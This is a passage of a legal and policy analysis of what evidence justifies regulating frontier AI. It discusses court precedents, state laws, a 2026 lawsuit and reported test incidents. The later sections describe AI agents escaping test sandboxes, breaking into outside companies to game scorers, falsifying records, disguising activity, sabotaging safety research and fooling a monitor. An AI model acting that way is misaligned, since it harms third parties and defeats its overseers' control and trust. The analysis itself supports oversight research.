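The Supreme Court was more demanding in *Industrial Union Department v. American Petroleum Institute* (1980), the *Benzene* case. Studies linked benzene, an industrial chemical, to leukaemia in workers who had breathed far more than the legal limit of 10 parts per million. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) had little evidence about lower exposures, but it cut the limit to 1 part per million because it assumed that no amount of a carcinogen is safe unless someone proves otherwise.

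The Court struck down the new limit. The leading opinion, which did not win a majority, held that the workplace safety law was aimed at significant risks rather than at eliminating all risk. OSHA therefore had to show that the old limit more likely than not left workers facing a significant risk. According to the opinion, a one-in-a-billion chance of dying of cancer from a drink of chlorinated water clearly could not be significant, but a reasonable person might well consider the risk significant if the odds were one in a thousand that regularly inhaling petrol vapour would be fatal.

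Those odds differ by a factor of a million, and the opinion did not specify where between them a risk becomes significant. They also describe the risk to one person, which can obscure the total number of deaths. If 330 million Americans each took one such drink a day, about 120 would die every year.

An agency would have to make the opposite conversion for a catastrophe. A 1% yearly chance of an attack that kills a million Americans gives each American a yearly risk of about 1 in 33,000. Over a 45-year working life, that is roughly 1 in 730, which is worse than the Court's example of a significant risk. If the yearly chance of the attack were 1 in 100,000, the working-life risk would be about 1 in 730,000, and the Court did not say whether a risk of that size is significant. An agency might also argue that a million deaths at once are worse than a million separate ones, but the Court did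 not consider that question in *Benzene*.

Under the leading opinion, OSHA could meet the test without scientific certainty, and it could err on the side of protecting workers if "a body of reputable scientific thought" supported its assumptions. OSHA later carried out a quantitative risk assessment and adopted the same limit of 1 part per million in 1987, nine years after its first attempt, so the evidence was apparently sufficient once the agency had analysed it.

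That analysis would be much harder for AI. OSHA could estimate the effect of low doses from deaths at high ones, but there is no record of AI-enabled epidemics from which to extrapolate. Justice Thurgood Marshall argued in dissent that the law did not contain the requirement the Court had imposed, and that the requirement would leave workers unprotected when science could not measure a risk. His criticism would be stronger for an AI risk if the harm could not be reversed.

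*Benzene* did not overrule *Ethyl*, because the courts were interpreting different laws. Despite the opposite outcomes, neither court required proof that the product had already harmed anyone at the levels in dispute. The EPA won with a large body of imperfect evidence about lead, while OSHA lost because it relied on a general assumption about carcinogens instead of assessing the risk from benzene at the old limit.

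### How courts review agencies now

American judges set aside an agency's decision if it is "arbitrary" or "capricious". Under *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983), the agency must examine the relevant data and explain how they led to its choice. In *Baltimore Gas and Electric v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (1983), the Supreme Court told judges to be most deferential when an agency makes predictions at the frontiers of science.

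Deference does not protect an agency that ignores a serious objection. In *Ohio v. EPA* (2024), the Supreme Court blocked an air pollution plan while litigation continued, because the EPA had probably failed to answer a comment properly. The plan's calculations covered 23 states, and commenters had asked whether the plan would still make sense if some states dropped out. If an AI developer pointed out a flaw in the tests and the agency did not address it, the developer could use this ruling much as it would use the EU judgment on titanium dioxide.

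Judges now defer less to agencies on what a statute means. For forty years they accepted any reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute by the agency that administered it. The Supreme Court ended that practice in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), and judges must now find the best reading themselves, though Congress can still expressly leave a matter to an agency's discretion. If a law allowed orders against models that pose an "unreasonable risk", judges would probably defer to the agency on whether amateurs did better with the model, but they would decide for themselves whether a risk that tests cannot rule out counts as a "risk" under the law.

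Under *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), an agency also needs clear authorisation from Congress before it may claim a power of vast economic and political significance. An agency that relied on an old consumer protection law to halt the training of advanced models would face a serious objection before any court looked at its evidence. Congress could avoid both problems by stating what an agency may order and how much evidence it needs.

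### The three state laws

The federal government has mostly relied on companies' promises. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which OpenAI and Anthropic signed on 29 September 2026, asks companies to commission outside safety checks. It has no mandatory timetable or sanction, according to EconoTimes' *California Nonprofits Seek Court Limits on More Capable AI Systems* (2026). Three states have gone further by passing laws on the most advanced, or "frontier", models.

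California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold. Its main duties fall on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, who must publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, publish a report when they release a new model, and report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. The law also protects whistleblowers. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a single incident of certain kinds will cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage.

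New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It also requires large developers to publish safety frameworks, but gives them only 72 hours to report a critical incident, according to *New York RAISE Act* (2026), from the news site The Paypers. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation. Illinois's SB 315, a similar law, takes effect at the same time. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), from the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028.

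None of these laws lets an official order a developer to add filters because tests suggest that a model is dangerous. The bill that New York's legislature passed in 2025 came closer. It would have forbidden developers to release a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the final version dropped that rule. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposes to build on the California and New York laws with regular risk reports and independent evaluators. Like those laws, these measures would mainly produce information.

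California can compel mitigation indirectly by penalizing large developers up to $1 million for each violation of their own published frameworks. If the developer in the virus case had promised filters for any model that gives amateurs meaningful help, the state's attorney general could sue it for releasing the model without them. The state would have to prove that the developer broke its promise, but not that the model was dangerous. However, the state could not enforce mitigations the developer never promised, and a developer can change its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons.

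The duties depend on computing power and revenue, so a state can impose them without evidence of danger. That makes them easy to defend as evidence-gathering measures. The reports and audits they require could also help a plaintiff who asks a court for stronger measures.

### The suit of 12 November 2026

Public Citizen, a consumer group, and three other nonprofits have asked a court in San Francisco for much more. They sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division under California's Unfair Competition Law, which allows courts to stop unlawful or unfair business practices. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) lists the five practices they attack:

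- recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI
- building artificial general intelligence, which would match people in most fields, or superintelligence, which would surpass them
- deploying advanced models that could cause a catastrophe
- deploying models that break into other people's computers
- deploying models that their developers may be unable to contain

The plaintiffs in Platkin LLP's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* first cite 2026 incidents in which AI agents broke into outside systems. They also say that the companies do not fully understand their models and have no reliable way to control them. They say that science and independent experts support the companies' own warnings of catastrophe.

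They want the judge to bar each company from developing or deploying anything more capable than its best system on the day of filing. EconoTimes reports that they also want to stop AI systems from autonomously conducting or directing research into more capable ones. By 13 November no defendant had filed a response, and Bot Mutiny had found no ruling.

### What the plaintiffs must show

A private plaintiff can sue under the Unfair Competition Law only if it has lost money or property because of the practice it challenges. ABC News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026) reports that the nonprofits say they diverted resources from other work to deal with AI risks. They probably make this claim to meet that requirement. In 2023, California's Supreme Court accepted a similar argument from a medical association, but said that money spent just to prepare a lawsuit would not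 count.

The plaintiffs must then prove that the practices are unlawful or unfair, on the usual civil standard of more likely than not. They do not have to prove that a catastrophe is more likely than not. A court might find it unfair to expose the public to a much smaller chance of disaster, but the plaintiffs would have to prove that the chance is real and that the practices' benefits do not justify it.

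Some of the plaintiffs' claims are stronger than others. Breaking into computers is illegal, although the companies may answer that they never intended the break-ins. California has no law against developing superintelligence, so the plaintiffs' challenge to that practice depends more heavily on the vaguer idea of unfairness and on public nuisance. Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026) explains that the plaintiffs treat both past incidents and possible future harm as a nuisance. *Reserve Mining* shows that a court may stop an activity on uncertain evidence of harm to health, but the judges in that case applied a law that specifically covered endangerment, and they did not close the plant immediately.

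If the plaintiffs want an order before trial, a California judge would consider how likely they are to win and how much harm each side would suffer in the meantime. A stronger showing on one can make up for a weaker showing on the other, much as a larger possible loss lowers the probability needed in the threshold formula. The plaintiffs would still need some prospect of winning, and the companies could point to the large and certain losses from a freeze.

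The requested order also goes well beyond what the best evidence supports. Proof that agents escaped during tests would support an order to improve containment, but the plaintiffs want to stop all progress in capability, even in a system that never leaves a secure computer. The judge would have to decide whether a new model is "more capable" if it writes better code but gives worse medical advice. California courts can decline relief under this law if granting it would make them do a regulator's job, and this order might well do so.

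Hetzscholdt (2026), in *Four nonprofits are suing OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, and SpaceX*, similarly finds the evidence of safety problems substantial but the case for this particular order much harder to make. He also criticises the plaintiffs for treating incomplete understanding of a model as an inability to control it. Engineers and doctors manage many things they cannot fully predict, so the plaintiffs need to show that the existing controls are inadequate for the risk.

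State governments have asked for narrower orders. The Florida Department of Legal Affairs sued OpenAI in June over harm that it says ChatGPT has already caused, including to suicidal users. In September it requested an order that would let OpenAI develop new models only under outside oversight, and the court had not ruled by mid-November. Eight other states want to stop OpenAI from developing self-improving models unless it can ensure they are aligned with human values. Florida's request would be easier to justify than a freeze, because OpenAI could comply by accepting oversight. The other states' condition might amount to a ban, since nobody yet knows how to prove alignment.

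### Executives' warnings as evidence

Much of the nonprofits' complaint consists of the defendants' own warnings about AI. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, put the chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly" at about 25%. Anthropic told investors in November 2026 that a catastrophic AI incident might be too large for the whole insurance industry to cover. Sam Altman said in 2015 that AI would "most likely lead to the end of the world".

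Courts generally admit a party's own statements as evidence against it. AI executives' warnings about their products deserve some weight because executives have a financial reason to play down the risks. The warnings are most useful as evidence of what a company knew. After its own executives' warnings, Anthropic could hardly argue that a disaster was unforeseeable.

The companies' statements are much weaker evidence of how likely a disaster is. Amodei's 25% is a personal estimate, and the plaintiffs quote it without a time period, a definition of "badly" or a method. It would exceed any plausible threshold for a significant risk if a judge accepted it as a measurement, but the objection that nobody can reliably estimate such probabilities applies to chief executives too. Anthropic's statement to investors concerns the possible size of a loss, not its probability. Companies also have a legal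 reason to list every serious danger in such documents, since investors can sue over omissions.

Some of the remarks were not made on behalf of the companies. Altman made his in 2015, before OpenAI existed, and Amodei's estimate is not an admission by Meta. The defendants can also quote the same people in reply. Amodei (2026) writes in his November essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, that the right choices can make the risks "very small". The companies' test results and incident records would therefore be more useful to a court than their leaders' predictions. By the *Benzene* standard, a warning could help justify a risk assessment but could not replace one.

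### The trigger in Amodei's outline

Amodei's essay proposes a federal law based on five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators working inside companies, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and "pacing the frontier". He rejects a general pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

In *AI*, a commentary on the essay, Parekh (2026) explains that the government could block a release or an internal training run. The main trigger would be a model reaching a capability threshold without matching safety and security measures. A qualified agency would test for biological, cyber, loss-of-control and national security risks, then apply the trigger through a defined process meant to prevent arbitrary or secret decisions. Parekh compares the result to a licence to train, because the agency could act without an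 imminent risk.

In the virus case, the agency would have to show that the model had reached the threshold for biology, but it would not have to estimate how many people would attempt an attack, which is the hardest step to support with evidence. The outcome would then depend on the developer's safeguards. But this kind of threshold leaves open whether inconclusive tests count as reaching it, and whether the agency or the developer must prove that the safeguards match it. If the developer had to prove this, the law would work much like a requirement for a safety case.

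The speed limit would require developers to wait before using a much stronger model to help build the next one, even without a finding of danger. Amodei suggests 60 to 90 days, compared with the 14 days Anthropic has adopted for itself, according to Parekh. Legislators would be judging the whole practice too risky to go unchecked, so they would need evidence for that judgement before passing the law. A fixed wait is easy to enforce, but it delays a well-protected model as long as a dangerous one.

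Terry (2026) reports in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that the outline met with a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called it "regulatory capture", as Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (2026). The suspicion is reasonable because compliance costs fall hardest on smaller companies. It is a reason to keep companies from writing the thresholds, but it does not show that the thresholds are unnecessary.

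Other critics think the outline asks too little. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Amodei gives little argument for his claim that careful work can reduce the risks to an acceptable level. If that claim is wrong for some capabilities, no safeguards would match them, and the agency would have to block such models indefinitely. The outline would permit that in principle, but an agency under commercial pressure might instead lower its standard for what counts as matching. Mowshowitz agrees with Amodei that states should remain free to go further and that complying with the law should not protect companies from lawsuits.

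### The proposed ban on superintelligence

*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, announced by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar on 3 September 2026, defines superintelligence as AI that matches or exceeds human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that could "easily be modified" to do so. The definition also covers AI able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. Common Dreams reports that the ban would also apply to systems able to subvert shutdown commands.

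A capability alone would therefore trigger the permanent ban, regardless of the safeguards around it or how unlikely misuse is. The bill would also pause advanced AI development, without requiring evidence about any particular model, until a new federal agency had rules and a way to review models. MeriTalk reports that the agency would have cabinet rank.

Congress could probably enact such a ban without meeting the *Benzene* test, because that test comes from a statute governing an agency. When someone challenges ordinary economic legislation, courts ask only whether it has a rational basis. According to *FCC v. Beach Communications* (1993), that basis may be "rational speculation unsupported by evidence or empirical data". American legislators thus have more freedom than EU legislators, who are also bound by the rule against conjecture. Developers might seek stricter review by arguing that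 the ban restricts speech.

The definition is the bill's weakest point. A November 2026 *Reason* article argued in its title that the ban "Would Criminalize Today's AI", and the definition's wording supports that reading. Current models already match skilled people in many fields, and the summary does not specify how many tasks make a "broad range". The ability to disempower humanity would be hard to establish, since nobody could safely run a realistic test of it. An agency would have to infer it from simpler tasks, and the model might recognise the tests.

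An indefinite pause would also do harm that the evidence for a particular danger may not justify. It would delay medical uses along with dangerous ones, and the delay could last years if the agency took that long to write its rules. Developers abroad could continue meanwhile. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sen. Bernie Sanders's office, partly answers this last objection by saying that the bill would direct the United States to seek international agreements against superintelligence. Until other countries joined, however, the pause would reduce only the risk from American companies.

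Supporters can reply that clear proof may not arrive until the catastrophe happens. That argument is strongest for systems far more advanced than today's, and a narrower bill could use it. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reported that support for the bill was unclear when its sponsors announced it. Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027, but President Trump could still veto the bill.

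## What current evidence about advanced AI can justify

By December 2026, the evidence about advanced AI ranged from break-ins that investigators could trace message by message to forecasts of catastrophes that had not happened. An authority applying the same EU tests to autonomous cyber harm, biological misuse and loss of control could therefore defend stronger measures against some of these risks than others.

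### AI agents that broke into real systems

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well two of its models could exploit software flaws. It ran them as agents in an environment that it had tried to cut off from the internet. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the agents got online through a flaw in an internal service and found other people's exposed login details. Between 11 and 13 July, they broke into parts of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, in an attempt to cheat on the test.

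METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated with help from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Roughly 95% of the agents ran on an unreleased research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released to the public. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) adds that agents often recognised that the attack was unrelated to their assignment, and that none alerted a human.

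Anthropic searched 141,006 of its evaluation runs and disclosed on 30 July that its Claude models had broken into three organisations. A fourth incident was in runs that the search had missed. In a later scan of about 481 million transcripts, Anthropic found no others as severe. In all four incidents, the instructions told the model that it had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left it connected. In the most serious one, Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository, and 15 systems installed it.

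The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, found similar conduct in its own tests that month. Its *Incident Report* lists 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented identities to pressure its maintainer. The maintainer refused, and the institute found no resulting harm.

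Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports a rate of 21% for Mythos 5 (nine of 43 runs). If the runs had been independent, a true rate from about 11% to 35% would fit that result. They were not fully independent, because one agent left behind accounts and instructions that later agents used, so the uncertainty is larger.

### Whether the models took the attacks for a simulation

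Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote in its recorded reasoning that its surroundings were simulated. If that belief explained the attacks, clearer instructions might have prevented them, and the attacks would be weak evidence about its behaviour in other settings. Anthropic tested this by rerunning the model from points in the log, with stronger signs that the targets were real. The model kept attacking and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports a replication of the British test in which the model often attacked even where it stated, when asked directly, that this would harm real people. The paper reports similar results for other companies' models.

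The weakness of such replications is that their targets really are simulated. In one Anthropic replication, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs, and two newer models did so in 31% and 33%. In every harmful run, however, the model treated something about the situation as fake. An automated auditor was trying to provoke bad behaviour. The percentages therefore help compare models but do not estimate how often a customer would see such behaviour.

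An authority that relied on the incidents would need to answer the simulation argument in writing. Otherwise a court could find that it had ignored a relevant factor, as the EU's experts ignored the clumping of titanium dioxide.

### What accidents in tests show about ordinary use

Developers can argue that customers do not use models this way. All three organisations had switched off the filters that normally block cyberattacks, to measure the models' full abilities, and had assigned tasks that required hacking. Some of the tasks were impossible, which led agents to look for other routes. OpenAI's test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board.

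In preliminary experiments, OpenAI found that models could be over 100 times less likely to attack outside systems when they had the instructions and software its customers get. Anthropic found that the filters on its released models would have blocked the three incidents it studied in depth. UK AISI saw no clear sign of similar activity outside tests, but could not say how likely such activity was.

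These are good reasons not to apply the test rates to ordinary use. They are also reasons to require the safeguards, because the low rates depend on them. Customers set impossible tasks too, and Anthropic does not know how often. The conduct also occurs outside hacking exercises. In simulated software and data work, Mythos 5 tried to escape its test environment in 59% of runs, although the newer Mythos 5.1 never did.

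Safeguards that cut the rate of attacks a hundredfold can still leave many attacks if enough people use a model. Suppose agents attack outside systems in 10% of impossible tasks without safeguards and in 0.1% with them. A million impossible tasks a month would produce 1,000 attacks with the safeguards on. These figures are invented, and a regulator would need real ones to judge the risk from a released model.

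Under *Bayer*, an authority can extend a restriction to untested uses if it can reasonably assume that they pose a similar risk. That assumption is reasonable for a developer's own research, where agents often run without the safeguards that customers get, but it is much weaker for a filtered product.

### Measures against cyber harm

Models broke into real companies, so the evidence goes well beyond conjecture. It would support an order to isolate risky tests from the internet, monitor agents while they work and report break-ins quickly. On 27 June, a security tool flagged suspicious activity by agents in the same OpenAI test, but the staff on call advised that the run did not need to stop. OpenAI did not link its agents to the Hugging Face attack until 20 July, a week after the attack ended. It believes its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the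 breach, though it expanded that monitoring after learning what had happened.

The authority would also have to check that the monitoring works. One of Anthropic's monitors flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because it accepted the model's reasoning that the setting was simulated. When Anthropic showed the monitor only the actions and their results, it flagged about 50%. An order that merely required "monitoring" could fail the suitability part of the proportionality test.

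A temporary halt to one model is also defensible if that model has already broken out. OpenAI stopped all training and use of its research model on 25 July, so it would have struggled to argue that an order to do so was excessive, although it might dispute that the AI Act covers internal research. Requiring a company to withdraw a released model would be harder to justify while filters appear to prevent the attacks. The incidents are a strong reason to begin the evaluation that Article 93 requires before a mitigation order.

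### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

Nobody has reported an epidemic that began with an AI model's advice, so the evidence on biological misuse comes from experiments. The most direct is a randomised trial by Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. In the summer of 2025, they gave 153 people with very little laboratory experience eight weeks in a laboratory. They assigned 77 to use the internet and leading AI models with the safety filters off, and the other 76 to use only the internet. Everyone worked without guidance on five tasks that together resembled the process of making a virus.

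The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks. Four of the AI users did (5.2%), compared with five of the others (6.6%), and the difference was not statistically significant. The AI users' success rate was 0.79 times that of the others, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The data are therefore compatible with AI cutting the success rate by about three quarters or multiplying it by about 2.6.

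The trial could not narrow this range because so few people succeeded. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. They later calculated that if AI doubled the odds of success, raising the success rate from 6.6% to about 12%, the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting the effect. If AI tripled the odds, the chance was still only 73%. A trial with an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds would need roughly 400 people in each group, more than five times as many as this trial had.

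Other results leaned towards a modest benefit. AI users succeeded more often at growing cells (68.8% against 55.3%), though the difference was just short of statistically significant. They also did better at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked. When Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose that analysis after the trial, which makes it weaker evidence than their planned comparison.

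A developer could cite the trial as evidence that a very large effect, such as a tenfold increase, is unlikely for those models and users, but not as proof that AI gives novices no help. Participants did not have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory or combine the steps into one project, all of which would make a real attack harder. However, the trial used models from mid-2025, and Hong and colleagues warn against treating their results as a worst case.

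### From written tests to an order for filters

The evidence that AI helps novices is much clearer for computer-based biology tasks than for laboratory work. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports that access to AI raised novices' accuracy on biology questions and coding tasks from about 5% to over 17%. The only benchmark without a gain asked for long answers about virology. The results may differ from those of the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues partly because laboratory work takes manual skills that are hard to convey in text. Participants in both groups of that trial found YouTube more helpful than any single AI model. Novices may also fail to notice when a model is wrong.

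Developers have since become more cautious, and several added safeguards in 2025 because they could not rule out that their models would meaningfully help novices. In its September 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic treated the model as having reached the lower of the company's two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, which concerns weapons that already exist. In November, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.2 had not reached the higher threshold, which concerns new kinds of weapons. Mowshowitz agreed in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, but doubted that such tests would give advance warning of a sudden jump in ability.

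Developers' statements that they "cannot rule it out" would be a weak basis for an order on their own. Denmark defended its ban on fortified food with a similar argument and lost. If the Commission combined those statements with the gains on written tasks and the faster progress through laboratory steps, its position would be closer to the Council's in *Pfizer*, where studies supported a link that nobody had measured. An epidemic would also be at least as hard to reverse as the antibiotic resistance at issue in that case.

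On that evidence, the Commission could probably defend requiring filters and customer vetting for a capable model that runs on the developer's servers. It would have to discuss the trial's inconclusive main result openly. It would also need separate evidence that filters work, because the models in the trial didn't have them. Because the laboratory evidence points to modest help at most, withdrawing a hosted model would be disproportionate as long as filters were a realistic alternative.

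Waiting for a trial with 800 participants to finish could delay an open-weight model's release by many months, and the developer would object. A smaller trial of the step that novices find hardest would be quicker and more proportionate, but it would leave the rest of the process untested.

### The argument for loss of control

The theoretical case for loss of control is older than today's models. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that a system pursuing almost any long-term goal would be more likely to achieve it if it kept running, gained resources and stopped people from changing the goal. If developers gave a capable enough system the wrong long-term goal, they might be unable to correct it. The argument provides a possible mechanism but no probability. It also assumes that AI systems will have stable long-term goals, which models that work on one task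 at a time may not have.

Some steps of the argument now have evidence behind them, while others are still extrapolation.

| Step | Evidence by December 2026 | Support |
|---|---|---|
| AI systems pursue tasks in ways their developers did not intend | Break-ins during tests at OpenAI, Anthropic and UK AISI | Strong |
| They deceive people or evade oversight | Some agents falsified records, and one disguised its activity when people challenged it | Partial |
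| They seek power or survival as lasting goals | Investigators found agents trying to complete or cheat on assigned tasks | Little |
| They defeat a determined effort to stop them | Staff shut the agents down after discovering them | None; extrapolation |
| People can never regain control | No comparable event | None; extrapolation |

The evidence on deception is mixed. METR found deliberately falsified tool records in over 7% of the transcripts it reviewed, but only in small experiments that were easy to spot. The agents were mostly trying to fool the automated scorer, and Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, wrote that they seldom seemed motivated to deceive humans. Anthropic found no attempts to evade oversight in its four incidents. In UK AISI's test, however, an agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless after someone publicly questioned its code.

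The agents' conduct also does not fit well with the prediction that AI systems will try to keep themselves running. Some of OpenAI's agents recruited others to end their own runs so that the group could learn how the scorer worked. This is evidence against a simple drive for survival, but it is also evidence that agents can coordinate against their developer's wishes, which might make a more capable group harder to stop. Another investigator, writing in a personal capacity in Planned Obsolescence, called the attack "a major warning shot".

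### Laboratory tests of sabotage

Researchers have also looked for misaligned behaviour in controlled tests. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, by Souly, Kirk and colleagues, tested whether four leading models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants in an AI company. It found no confirmed sabotage, though two of the models often refused to take part in the research. In later tests, UK AISI found that Anthropic's Mythos Preview continued sabotage at about twice the rate of Opus 4.6. The institute cautions that it tested few scenarios and that models may behave differently because they recognise a test.

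In Anthropic's simplified simulation of the Hugging Face attack, none of the eight production models tested carried out the attack. A version of Opus 4.8 that researchers had deliberately trained to exploit flaws in its tasks carried it out in 38% of runs, which suggests that such training may be one cause. If that result holds outside the simulation, checking training tasks for exploitable flaws could reduce the risk at far less cost than halting training.

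### Expert forecasts and their spread

Researchers use forecasts to try to estimate the parts of AI risk that they cannot test. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024) surveyed 2,778 AI researchers, whose median estimate was a 5% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power. The average was about 16%, because some researchers gave much higher figures. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, the median AI expert put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, while the median forecaster with a strong track record put it at 0.38%.

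The answers also depend on the question's wording. When Grace and colleagues asked other participants only about catastrophes that resulted from humans failing to control AI, the median rose to 10%. Loss of control is only one way AI could cause such a catastrophe, so it cannot be more likely than AI causing one by any means. The result suggests that many researchers had no firm estimate in mind.

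Forecasts like these are a poor basis for an order to one company, even if they are roughly right. They cover all AI systems over decades, whereas the authority must show what a particular model adds to the risk and how much of that added risk the order would remove. The forecasts can still justify spending public money on research and asking developers about their precautions.

### Measures against loss of control

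The early steps in the argument have enough support to satisfy the EU's rule against conjecture. But the claim that a current model could permanently escape control probably does not, because the *International AI Safety Report* found in February that systems lacked the necessary abilities. The untested step in *Pfizer* was whether doctors would one day prescribe a useful drug. It is much harder to judge whether a future AI system would defeat people trying to shut it down.

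An authority could use existing evidence to require outside testing for sabotage and deception, monitoring of internal agents, and a tested procedure for shutting them down. These measures address conduct investigators have already seen and would produce better evidence about the later steps. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) similarly argues that test environments must prevent harm whether or not models behave as expected.

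The authority could also temporarily stop a particular training run if the model had evaded its controls. An indefinite halt to all advanced training would need much stronger evidence, because the decisive steps in the argument for it rest on theory and forecasts. Legislators may choose a lower tolerance for risk, but an authority acting under existing EU law would still need scientific data.

### Evidence that companies hold

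Outsiders know about most of these incidents only because companies disclosed them, and the investigators depended on the companies for access. The Decoder reports that Hugging Face had contacted the FBI before OpenAI realised its own models were responsible. METR's investigators then spent six days at OpenAI's offices. OpenAI set the dates they could examine and could remove non-public information from their report. METR said that, apart from redactions it marked, OpenAI had removed nothing important to its conclusions.

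There were more than a thousand very long transcripts, too many for the investigators to read themselves, so they relied heavily on AI agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the attack. They could not rule out that the model had misled them. They also acknowledged that worries about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders had influenced some of their edits, though they stood by their conclusions. An authority that could demand the records would not have this worry, because its access would not depend on an invitation.

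Outside access was valuable despite these limits. OpenAI said the agents were looking for solutions to their tasks, but METR concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. This difference affects prevention, because hiding the answers would not stop agents that are trying to manipulate the scoring.

METR again had access to internal data for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November. It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster. In a separate review, METR found that Anthropic's August risk report had understated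 the acceleration.

Anthropic's reason for the redactions is plausible, since publishing methods that speed up AI research could increase the risk that METR was assessing. But the redactions mean that readers have to trust METR's judgement. A court would not accept an order from the Commission based on a conclusion whose evidence the Commission had never seen. The Commission has the power to request the unredacted material from Anthropic, and could show it to the judges in confidence.

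On 10 November, Anthropic stated in a securities filing that it had met its safety policy's threshold for AI-accelerated progress. The company meets the threshold if it observes or expects a large enough speed-up. Anthropic said it was relying on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", not on what it had observed from current models. This does not strictly contradict METR's estimate, which covered only well-specified tasks.

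When a company acts on its own forecast that research will accelerate rapidly, that is useful evidence that the company considers the acceleration foreseeable. It is only weak evidence that the acceleration will happen, because outsiders cannot check the company's reasons. Faster research is also not itself a harm. The Commission could use the forecast to justify asking for the data behind it and arranging tests of the next model, but it would need the results before restricting anything.

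Acceleration would also make evidence go out of date sooner. About eight months passed between the start of the biology trial and its publication. If models now improve twice as fast, a new trial that took just as long to publish would miss as much progress as a 16-month one would have before. An authority could respond by testing each major model on a few critical steps instead of waiting for one large study.

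### The three risks compared

The table below is analysis, since no court or regulator has yet ruled on any of these measures. Each measure would also need legal authority and an examination of its costs.

| Risk | Best evidence | Main gap | Strongest measure the evidence could support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous cyber harm | Break-ins to real systems during tests, confirmed by logs and partly by outside investigators | How often it would happen in ordinary use with safeguards on | For tests and internal research, compulsory isolation and monitoring, and a temporary halt to a model that has broken out; for released models, safeguards and incident reports |
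| Biological misuse | Clear gains for novices on computer tasks; an inconclusive laboratory trial that leans towards modest help | Whether current models help novices finish real laboratory work, and how many people would try | Filters and customer vetting for hosted models; a short hold on publishing a capable model's weights during independent tests |
| Irreversible loss of control | Agents that exceeded their tasks, coordinated and sometimes deceived | Whether any system could defeat efforts to stop it, and whether the loss would be permanent | Outside testing, monitoring and shutdown procedures; a time-limited stop to a training run whose model has evaded controls |
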